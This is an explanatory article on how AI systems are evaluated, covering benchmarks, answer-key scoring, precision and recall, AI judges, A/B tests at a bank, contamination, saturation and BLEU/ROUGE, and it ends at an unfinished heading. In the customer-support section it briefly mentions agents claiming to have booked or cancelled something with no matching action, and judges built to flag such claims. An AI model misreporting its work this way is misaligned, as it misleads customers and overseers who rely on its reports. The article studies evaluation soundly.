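# How AI systems are evaluated: from accuracy scores to AI judges, and where each method fails

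## What an AI evaluation consists of and how its methods changed

AI evaluation measures how an AI system behaves in order to support a decision or claim about it, such as which version a developer should release or whether a company can trust a chatbot with its customers. The most common method is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring answers, which lets people compare systems under the same conditions. Benchmarks go back to the 1980s. Most of the other methods in daily use took shape after 2018, when language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text) began to do many tasks instead of one. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

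### The parts of an evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a test as giving the system an input and then applying grading logic to its output. To draw a conclusion from such tests, an evaluator has to settle six things, illustrated below for an imaginary bank that wants a language model to answer its customers' questions.

| Part | At the bank |
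|---|---|
| System tested | The language model, with the instructions, tools and company documents that the bank has connected to it |
| Items | 500 past messages from customers |
| Conditions | One attempt per message, access to account records, at most ten turns of conversation |
| Scoring rule | A reply passes if it sends the customer to the correct department |
| Aggregate score | The percentage of messages that pass |
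| Claim | "The assistant is ready to take first contact with customers" |

An evaluation rarely tests a model alone. A system that takes many steps with tools to finish a task is an agent, and its score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools, limits and scoring. Test conditions affect scores even on simple questions. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, warns in a 2026 lecture that a formatting mismatch alone can take a model from 60% to near zero, and adds that it is far easier to lose performance with a prompt than to gain it (Lambert, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*).

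How results are aggregated changes what the score means. Suppose the assistant resolves any given request three times out of four, and the bank runs each request three times. The average success rate is 75%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The bank could accurately report any of these figures. Anthropic recommends the strictest, the chance that all three succeed, for agents that deal with customers, who expect the agent to work every time.

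### One assistant, four ways of scoring

The least expensive way to score the bank's assistant is to have a program compare its answers with an answer key, a stored set of correct answers. This works well for routing because each message belongs to one department. An expert has recorded the correct department for each message, and the program counts how often the assistant's choice matches. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), a paper on an agent that sorts customers' cases in a regulated business, reports accuracy gains of up to 30.6% over the older system on synthetic scenarios.

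An assistant's written replies are harder to score because no answer key lists every acceptable wording. For example, "Your card left us on Monday" and "It has been in the post since the 12th" may both be right. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, avoid the need for such a list by counting the words that a reply shares with a reference text. In open-ended conversation, those counts correlate only weakly with human judgment, according to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which describes the support agents at the digital bank Nubank.

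A suite of varied tasks covers more of the job. Anthropic describes an example suite for customer support, with refunds, cancellations and handovers to a human, and works through the case of a frustrated customer who wants a refund. Afterwards, a program checks whether the ticket is closed, whether the refund went through, and whether the assistant verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to 100 or less. The program reads the database because an agent may write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. A varied suite has no obvious single score. If an assistant handles nine refunds in ten correctly but fails half the cancellations, its average depends on how many of each the designers included.

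Unlike these two scores, A/B tests involve customers. Nubank, which has more than 100 million users, gave different customers different versions of the assistant and compared the outcomes. It tracked a promoter score, based on asking customers right after a conversation whether they would recommend the service, and the self-service rate, the share of requests resolved without a human. On questions about card delivery, the new agent beat earlier variants by 37 percentage points on the promoter score and by 29 on self-service. Its promoter score was still 10 points below that of expert staff. The bank cares about both outcomes in their own right, but improving one can worsen the other. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent that passes every angry customer to a human will score better on satisfaction and worse on self-service.

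An AI judge is an AI model that grades the output of an AI system. It can grade free-text replies that an answer key can't, and can do so before any customer sees them. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes the instructions for one such judge, in the form of a rubric, or written list of criteria. The judge is instructed to rate from 1 to 5 whether the agent followed the company's prescribed steps in the correct order, and to raise a flag if the agent claimed to have booked, sent or cancelled something without a matching successful tool call.

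An AI judge may not apply a rubric as a person would, so evaluators need to compare its grades with human ones case by case. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, automated grades matched human ones 76–92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration. If those qualities were rated yes or no, random guessing would have produced 50% agreement.

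At Nubank, AI judges first score each new version on real or simulated conversations, and only versions that match or beat the current scores go on to an A/B test with customers. Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation between the judges' scores and the A/B test results. A bank would want that evidence before relying on the judges, but it comes from a single company's deployments and from the people who built them.

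### Validity and reliability

Validity is how far a score supports a conclusion drawn from it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. From this 75% score, one person might conclude that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, and another that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The second conclusion needs far more evidence, but even the first needs some, because olympiad problems call for school mathematics and linear algebra is mostly a university subject. Whether a benchmark is valid therefore depends on the conclusion its scores are used to support.

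"Mathematical reasoning" and "helpfulness" are constructs, qualities that nobody can observe directly and that a test can only estimate from examples. The link between construct and test is often weak. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks. According to *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the review found that the phenomenon of interest, the task and the scoring metric routinely fail to match. NIST makes the same criticism of capability claims in general.

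A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so running the same test twice on the same model gives slightly different scores. Across three runs each of 14 models, Lambert reports a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a much larger multiple-choice exam. He treats a gap of about one point between the scores in two companies' press releases as noise. The reliability of a test is separate from the reliability of the system being tested, since a test can consistently show that an assistant fails a quarter of the time.

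A benchmark reaches saturation when leading systems score too close together, or too near the maximum, for anyone to tell them apart. Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data.

### Four overlapping phases

The four ways of scoring the bank's assistant came into wide use at different times, and each addressed a problem that the existing methods had not solved.

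AI evaluation began with accuracy scores. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) traces benchmarking to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, under which research groups worked on the same data and agreed to be scored the same way. Without shared data, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better method or an easier test. For roughly three decades, the standard experiment had one task, such as recognising the object in a photograph, and one headline number. Researchers trained the system on part of the data and counted its correct answers on the rest.

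That recipe assumes that everybody knows what the task is, an assumption that language models gradually undermined from about 2018. Translation, summarising and question answering had been separate fields with separate tests. In April 2025, Cao, Hong and colleagues argued in *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era* that once a single model does all of them by producing text, the boundaries between tasks blur and every prompt becomes its own task.

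Researchers responded by combining many tests into one benchmark. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, appeared in 2018, and models saturated it a year later, according to Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (2025). SuperGLUE followed in 2019, MMLU in 2020, and BIG-bench, with hundreds of tasks, in 2022. Most of these were still scored by counting right answers, but the claims based on the scores had broadened from skill at one task to general knowledge or reasoning, which made validity a bigger problem.

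Evaluators added real-world checks because they suspected that a high score might not mean a useful tool. Public voting on chatbots' answers began in 2023, as did SWE-bench, which takes its items from real bug reports. Larger efforts came later, including OpenAI's GDPval in 2025, with tasks written by professionals who average 14 years in their industries, and deployments like Nubank's. That suspicion persists, as it did when Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026. Lambert says the differences on headline benchmarks were too small to show which to use, so people found out by using them.

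Assessing real-world impact is still the least developed of the four approaches. Burden and colleagues found only four papers on it among the roughly 125 they surveyed. In August 2026, the US standards agency NIST was still asking for comments on a first draft of a method for assessing impact, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

AI judges spread from 2023, because models were now writing long answers to open questions and human graders were too slow and expensive to read them all. Huyen cites a report by LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI applications, which found that AI judges did 58% of the evaluations on its platform that year. That figure covers only one company's customers, who were probably early adopters. But by 2026, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI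 bodies, defined automated evaluation as automatic grading, "often by an LLM" (a large language model). It also warns that automating favours qualities a machine can easily score over the ones an evaluator cares about. AI judging is also circular, because a program that grades free text has to recognise the same content in different words, and the best programs for that are language models, the same kind of system being tested.

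These phases are ordered more by the problems they addressed than by date. AI judges were already common before GDPval, Nubank's A/B tests and many of the other large studies of AI in real use. The earlier methods also remained in use as new ones arrived. Holding back test data, for example, is the oldest precaution in the field, and in 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* presents the programme as more rigorous than public benchmarks.

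Other studies mix the methods. For K-Bench, Brueckner and colleagues took 178 opening requests that users had sent to a scientific AI service, ran nine models on each, and had three AI judges score the results without an answer key. The judges ranked the models in largely the same order, but they disagreed on which model came first and on whether none, one or two of the nine met the standard of work that a scientist would accept with minor edits.

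### Other ways of dividing the field

The outline above has four phases, but Cao and colleagues describe two transitions. The first, from specific tasks to general capabilities, is the blurring of task boundaries. The second, from manual to automated evaluation, includes AI judges and the automatic writing and updating of test items. They don't treat studies of real users as a separate transition. They are most concerned that test sets have to stay finite while the range of things models can do keeps growing, a mismatch that neither transition removes.

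Burden and colleagues sort AI evaluation research into six paradigms by its goals, methods and research culture. Benchmarking accounts for 57% of their papers. Exploratory work, which tests hypotheses about why a system behaves as it does, makes up 14%, and construct-oriented work, which borrows from psychology to infer underlying abilities, makes up 12%. "Evals" in the narrow sense, the search for unsafe behaviour, account for 10%, engineering work that seeks guarantees of performance for 7.9%, and work on real-world impact for 3.2%. They chose the papers partly for variety, so these shares are a rough guide at best to how common each paradigm is. In this scheme, AI judges are one of several ways to apply a rubric rather than a separate paradigm. Safety testing and formal guarantees are more prominent than they would be in a history of scoring methods.

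Huyen asks the narrower question of how people can evaluate a system that does a task better than they do. Experts' recorded verdicts are then no longer a safe standard, and she proposes three strategies. The first is to check functional correctness, meaning whether the output does its job, for instance by running the code a model has written. The second is to use AI judges. The third is comparative evaluation, in which a person or a model only picks the better of two answers. This assumes that people who cannot score an answer can often still tell which of two is better. Huyen notes that this method does not suit questions that call for a correct answer, such as whether mobile phones cause brain tumours, because votes only record opinion.

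She leaves open whether a judge can be weaker than the model it grades. The argument for weaker judges is that judging is easier than producing, since anyone can have an opinion about a song but few people can write one. That comparison leaves out factual accuracy, which a judge has to check when a customer asks a bank about an overdraft fee.

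## Scoring answers against a fixed key

Scoring against an answer key starts with data the system has not seen. A bank that wants to catch card fraud might have 50,000 past payments that investigators have marked as fraudulent or legitimate. Its engineers set aside 10,000 of them as a held-out test set and train the system on the other 40,000. They then run the system on the test set and compare its output with the investigators' marks.

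Teams hold back test data because a system can score well on its training data just by memorising it. A system that stored all 40,000 training payments and looked each one up would score 100% on them but be useless on tomorrow's. Careful teams also keep a third portion, the validation set, for choosing between versions of the system. If they tried fifty versions on the test set and kept the best, some of its score would be luck with those particular 10,000 payments.

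### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is the share of items on which the system's answer matches the key. It works well when all the possible answers are fairly common and all mistakes are about equally serious. Neither condition holds for fraud detection. If 100 of 10,000 test payments are fraudulent, a system that answers "no" every time is 99% accurate without catching any fraud. A detector that flags 280 payments, 80 of them correctly, catches most of the fraud but has a lower accuracy of 97.8%.

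| | Always "no" | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, flagged (true positives, TP) | 0 | 80 |
| Legitimate, flagged (false positives, FP) | 0 | 200 |
| Fraud, missed (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 20 |
| Legitimate, left alone (true negatives, TN) | 9,900 | 9,700 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 97.8% |
| Precision | undefined | 28.6% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.42 |

The useless system has the higher accuracy. The other measures in the table leave out the 9,700 or more easy cases that inflate it:

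- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged payments that really are fraud
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of fraud that the system flags
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A system with 100% precision and 1% recall has an ordinary average of about 50% but an F1 of about 2%.

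The same problem occurs in real evaluations. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to look for badly written multiple-choice questions, following 19 rules from education research. Violations were rare in exam questions written by teachers, so a baseline that always answered "not flawed" reached 93% accuracy, but its F1 was zero because it found no flaws. GPT-5 had a lower accuracy of 87% but an F1 of 0.37, because it found some of the flaws.

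F1 can also mislead, because it ignores true negatives. The same researchers found that 54% of the questions in their sample already existed online. A trivial detector that flagged every question therefore had 54% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.70, slightly above the 0.68 of their best detector. All of these scores are hard to interpret without a trivial system's score for comparison.

### Turning a model's output into an answer

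A language model outputs text, so evaluators have to decide how to extract an answer from it before they can score it, unlike with a fraud detector that outputs only yes or no.

Raschka, who writes tutorials on building language models, shows the simplest method on a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The question is how many ways there are to put four distinguishable balls into two indistinguishable boxes. The options are 7, 11, 16 and 8, and the correct answer is 8, option D. A program gives the model the question and the lettered options, and ends the prompt with "Answer: ". It lets the model generate up to eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and records the first A, B, C or D that appears.

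Details of the extraction rule can change the result. Raschka's code, which he offers as a simplified illustration, accepts uppercase or lowercase letters anywhere in a word. If a model wrote "The answer is D", the program would record A, from the first letter of "answer". The end of the prompt makes a single-letter reply likely, but a model that tends to write full sentences would lose points.

The other common method uses the model's token probabilities instead of a written reply. Before producing a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The evaluator compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the answer should start, and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice. A variant scores each option's full text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which favours short options unless the evaluator corrects for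 length.

The two methods can disagree about the same model on the same question. Suppose that after "Answer: " a model puts 70% of its probability on "Let", as the start of "Let's count the cases", 5% on A and 4% on D. Probability scoring records A, which is wrong. If the model could write a full response, it might count the cases and arrive at D, the correct answer. Another model may put most of its probability on the right letter but write an answer that the program cannot parse, so it loses the point only when the written answer is scored. Balepur and colleagues consider first-token probabilities too brittle, and asked their models for a structured reply containing the chosen option. Probability scoring is still useful for models that have not yet learned to follow instructions. Random guessing among four options gets 25% under either method, but scores from the two methods don't belong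 in one ranking.

Questions without answer options avoid guessing, but they need a rule for when two answers are the same, since ½ and 0.5 should both count. In *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a set of 338 very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, a model submits a short Python function, and a program runs it and compares the result with the key. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, where one formula can take many equivalent forms. They gave the agents specific values to plug in, so that every answer became a number or a short list of numbers. They chose this over having an AI judge compare formulas, which they saw as an extra source of error. They later found that two of the prompts had not fully fixed the conventions, and they had to widen the key to accept more than one answer.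 The reviewers' guidelines for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, also warn that automatic matching sometimes marks a right answer wrong.

### How far chance can move a score

A test set is a sample of the questions that somebody could have asked, and another sample would have given another score. If the items are independent draws, the standard error of an accuracy p on n items is

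SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% margin is 1.96 times as wide, about 3.5 points either way, so the model's accuracy on the wider pool of questions could plausibly be from 76.5% to 83.5%. This noise adds to the run-to-run variation that Lambert measured, which would exist even if the questions never changed.

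A comparison of two models is even noisier, because both scores can be off. If one model scores 80% and the other 78% on separate sets of 500 items, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so the 2-point gap could easily be noise. Many neighbouring models on leaderboards are separated by 2 points or less.

Models on a leaderboard usually answer the same items, so an evaluator can compare two models using only the items that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the 2-point gap, 10 items out of 500, arose because the first model got 10 items right that the second missed, and the second got none right that the first missed. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about once in 500 times. But if the first model was right on 50 of the disputed items and the second on 40, chance could easily explain the gap. The overall scores are the same in both cases,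 so a reader needs the item-level results to tell them apart.

In *TheoPhysEval*, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, including all 46 that Claude Opus 5.5 solved. If two agents were equally good and there were three problems that only one of them solved, the same agent would solve all three one time in four. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once and warn about the uncertainty. Astra's score is strong evidence that it can do this kind of calculation, but its lead is weak evidence that it does it better than Opus.

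Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. At 80% accuracy, a margin of one percentage point takes about 6,150 items. A test of that size is feasible with school-level questions but close to impossible with research-level ones, so the hardest benchmarks tend to be the noisiest. FrontierMath's top tier has 43 problems, so the score of a model that solved half of them would have a margin of 15 percentage points.

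### Wrong answer keys

The margin of error doesn't account for mistakes in the key. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, because the question is unclear, several options are right, or the key is wrong. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had a fault, and 33 of those had the wrong answer in the key. One logic question counts one formula as right and another as wrong, although the two are equivalent and differ only by a pair of brackets.

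Faulty questions limit how high a good model can score. Ten models scored between 55% and 60% on the full virology set, and between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. The ranking also changed, though that finding is less solid than the rise in scores. Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th place to joint first, but the first ranking covered more models, and Llama had trailed the top score by only three points on 100 questions.

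Errors have been more common in harder benchmarks. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all 1,143 had wrong answer keys, since some needed changes only to the worked solution. The eight models they tested scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the question or the stored answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which builds the Qwen models and so has a stake in such scores, but they have published the revised items for others to check.

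Answer keys contain errors partly because experts make mistakes on hard problems and partly because of how people select the questions. The guidelines for *Humanity's Last Exam* told reviewers to discard any exact-match question that a model had answered correctly. A model's answer almost never matches a wrong key, so this filter removes many sound questions but keeps nearly all the flawed ones. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and models can solve 80% of the rest, the filter leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 flawed ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%. Reviewers might catch some of these errors, but the guidelines estimate three to five minutes per question and don't require reviewers to check an answer if doing so would take more than five.

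*TheoPhysEval* shows that once models are about as good as the people who write the key, a mismatch can mean that the key is wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Without that step, the benchmark would have counted the experts' mistakes as the model's. But only disagreement prompts a second look, so an answer is still marked correct when the model and the expert make the same mistake.

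The remedy for a bad key is to recheck it, which takes as much expertise as writing it did. *HLE-Verified* used two independent teams of experts to propose each repair and a third group to decide between them. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, offer a cheaper way to decide where to look. They start from a model that psychologists use for exams, in which the probability that a test-taker matches the key on an item is

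P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b the item's difficulty, a how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers, and c the chance of matching the key by guessing. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The parameter d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong test-taker matches the key, which is close to 1 on a sound question. When the key is wrong, stronger models pick the stored answer less often, so a curve with d = 0 fits better than one with d near 1. Land and Bikel fitted both curves to each item, using answers from 114 models to about 19,000 questions, and flagged the 874 items that the d = 0 curve fitted better.

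GPT-5.4 weighed the opinions of several strong models and judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. Strong models had also flagged those items, so the result is good enough to give a human reviewer a shortlist but is a weaker measure of how many keys are wrong. Land and Bikel also traced many errors to older benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Later benchmarks had reused its items, including the mistakes.

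Revising test questions can introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by language models. According to Balepur and colleagues, the share of questions with a "wrong" option that is also correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. In one question about how much an atomic number changes, the correct answer is listed as "zero", but "does not change" is marked wrong. They also asked GPT-5.2 to fix flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions that broke two or more writing rules fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the questions gained a new flaw.

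### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A correct answer doesn't prove that the system used the skill the test is meant to require. It may have used a shortcut, which is a pattern in the test items that predicts the correct answer.

The usual check is to remove a part of the item that should be necessary for answering it. For multiple choice, a model is shown the options without the question. If it still does much better than chance, the options contain clues to the answer. *BenchMarker* includes a question about recycling in which the right answer is a soda can and the other options are styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could pick the soda can without considering the question, because it is the only drink listed.

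But a model could also work out from the list that the question was probably about recycling and then answer that question, which is closer to reasoning than to cheating. To separate the two, Balepur and colleagues had three strong models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. They counted a correct answer as a shortcut only if the guessed question did not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts. The figure was 31% on HellaSwag, a set of everyday scenes with four possible endings that a language model helped to write.

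Ten models scored no higher overall on the items with these shortcuts than on the others, and their ranking did not change when the researchers removed those items. However, the method only detects cues in the answer options, so other kinds of shortcut could still affect scores.

The obvious remedy is to drop the options. *TheoPhysEval* goes further by using problems whose answers are numbers that nobody could plausibly guess. Removing the options, however, brings back the difficulty with matching answers described above, and some tasks have no short answer.

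### Contamination and overfitting

A held-out test set only works if it stays out of the training data. Language models train on a large part of the public web, where researchers publish their benchmarks, so contamination is likely. Overfitting to a test happens more slowly and doesn't require a leak. Developers try many ideas, keep whatever raises the score on a well-known benchmark, and end up with systems that suit its particular items.

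One way to measure both is to rebuild a famous test and see whether scores drop. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new pictures by following the original recipe for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the systems ranked in nearly the same order, and those that had improved most on the old pictures had improved even more on the new ones. Overfitting doesn't easily explain this pattern, and the new pictures were probably a bit harder. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), a later replication, compared scores on GSM8K with scores on newly written problems of the same difficulty. This time, the leading models did about as well on both sets, but the worst-affected models lost roughly ten points.

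Evidence of leaked items has accumulated since. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 had to fill in a hidden option from MMLU questions and reproduced the original wording more than half the time. Subject knowledge would not supply the exact wording of a wrong option. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores answers by how much people would like them, agreed with the key on 78% of the items whose keys were wrong, against 38% for similar models. It must have learned something about the benchmark itself, either from its training data or because its developers had tuned it too closely to the test. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly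 contaminated".

It is less clear how much contamination inflates scores. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found 45% of the MMLU items they sampled online. Ten models averaged 85% on those items and 75% on the rest, but on eight of the 12 benchmarks the models did slightly worse on the items that were online. Being online is only a rough sign that a question was in the training data, and questions that end up on flashcard sites may differ in difficulty from those that don't. Removing the online items did not change the ranking of the ten models. Contamination seems to distort scores more than rankings, at least when, as here, the models' scores are far apart and the models were trained on much the same web text.

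Keeping the test private is the most direct defence. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's problems. Zhang and colleagues built a bank of 220,000 exam questions in Chinese and draw a new set of 1,000 for each test run. More than 30 graduate students screened the original questions, with two checking each one, and a language model then wrote variants of the 78,000 that passed. Because each model gets a different set of questions, raw scores are not strictly comparable, so the researchers report each score relative to a reference model's.

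Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds a private test. They can't check the key, which matters given how many keys turn out to be wrong, and they can't see who else has access. For example, OpenAI paid for the first 300 problems in FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI owns them and can see the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. So OpenAI, whose models are on the leaderboard, has access to much of the test, while its competitors do not. Using a private test also makes it less secret, because testing a model on a company's servers means sending the company the questions.

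The alternative is to keep adding new, dated questions. LiveCodeBench, which started in 2024, collects programming contest problems along with their release dates, so evaluators can choose to test a model only on problems released after its training data ends. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of 106 theoretical physics problems, is meant to grow in the same way, with timestamped additions from newly published research. This makes the test open to inspection and hard to memorise. But someone has to keep finding material, and the newest models have the fewest eligible problems. Difficulty may also vary between periods, which makes scores from different periods hard to compare. The method also depends on developers honestly reporting when their training data ends.

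New questions are rarely entirely new, either. The contributors to *TheoPhysEval* often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its parameters, so the answer was new but the method was already published. Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems without web access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the physics literature. Few people would call that cheating, since physicists know the literature too. A new question rules out only recall of the answer itself, and Chandra and colleagues can't fully guarantee even that, because some of the contributors had used AI tools when working out their solutions.

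### Saturation

A benchmark with a sound key and no leaks can still stop being useful because the best systems all do equally well on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, and define a saturation index as exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the top five systems are indistinguishable and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation.

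That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of items, instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the analysis. For a 500-item benchmark on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 88%, using the full 500 gives an R of about 1 and an index of 0.36, which they class as moderate. Using the square root, about 22, lowers R to 0.2 and raises the index to 0.96, or very high. When they checked the effect of switching to the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the order of the benchmarks was much the same. Using the full number can only lower the index, so 29 of 60 is on the high side.

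Benchmarks tended to be less saturated if they had more items or were newer. Of those less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, though this difference alone was not statistically significant. Private test sets saturated about as much as public ones, but the sample contained only four private sets, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no visible difference. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

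If every leading model gets nearly everything right on a valid test, the models can do the task, and it makes sense to retire the test. Saturation is a problem when scores bunch together for some other reason, such as a small test set or errors in the answer key that cap scores.

The standard response is to write harder questions, but these don't stay hard for as long as they used to. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic programming tasks. OpenAI has since reported that the leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited the new benchmark for flawed tasks, as it had the old one.

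Each round also takes more expert time than the one before. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so only a few people can write such problems and even fewer can check them. Harder tests are therefore smaller and have more errors in their keys. A benchmark can keep only the questions that current models fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did. This guarantees low scores at first, but the resulting mix of questions doesn't match what anyone would meet in real work. *TheoPhysEval* instead kept whatever the physicists sent in, and one agent had a nearly perfect score by the time it was published. The test can still separate weaker systems, such as the open model GLM 5.3, which solved 21 of the 50 problems.

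A cheaper option is to keep the old questions and look more closely at the answers. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took eight models with nearly tied scores on each of four benchmarks and had an AI judge rank their answers in a knockout tournament. The tournament cost about a third as much as having the judge compare every pair of answers, and it produced largely the same rankings. This shows that the tournament is efficient, but the judge's rankings could still be wrong, because they no longer rest on the key.

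## Evaluating general-purpose models and agents

People ask language models for everything from translations to apology emails for angry customers, and most of these requests have too many good answers to list in an answer key. Agents are also difficult to evaluate because they may spend an hour editing files, running commands and searching the web before writing a final message. An evaluator who grades only that message can miss most of the work.

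### Scoring free text by word overlap

The best-known measure of word overlap with a reference text is BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002 for scoring machine translation. It counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a modified n-gram precision with a brevity penalty, on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar). The usual version uses runs of one to four words:

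BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word runs that do, and so on. The precision is "modified" because a word counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Otherwise a translation that only repeated "the" would have a perfect p₁. The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the system's text is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the reference and c that of the system's text.

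Suppose a bank's reference reply is "Your new card left our office on Monday", and two assistants answer the same customer.

| | "Your new card left our office on Friday" | "We sent your replacement card out on Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Two-word runs | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Three-word runs | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Four-word runs | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| BLEU | 0.84 | 0 |

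The reply with the wrong day scores 0.84 and the correct paraphrase scores 0, because one zero among the four precisions makes their product zero. BLEU normally pools its counts over a test set, where zeros are rare, and software for scoring single sentences often adds a small constant to avoid them. Neither adjustment would put these two replies in the right order. Even if BLEU counted only single words and two-word runs, the scores would be 0.87 and 0.27. The brevity penalty does work as intended. The fragment "Your new card left" has perfect precision at every length, but it is half as long as the reference, so its score drops to exp(−1), or 0.37.

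ROUGE, a family of measures from 2004, is more common for summaries. Its basic form measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the system's text, so a summary loses points for leaving something out. In the bank's case, each reply is as long as the reference, so its recall equals its precision, and ROUGE also gives a higher score to the reply with the wrong day.

Writing more references helps, but nobody can write down every good reply. Overlap scores are still easy to compute and repeatable, and over thousands of sentences they can distinguish a poor translation system from a decent one. They are least useful for comparing two good systems, because word counts don't measure most of the remaining differences.

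### Combining many tasks into one score

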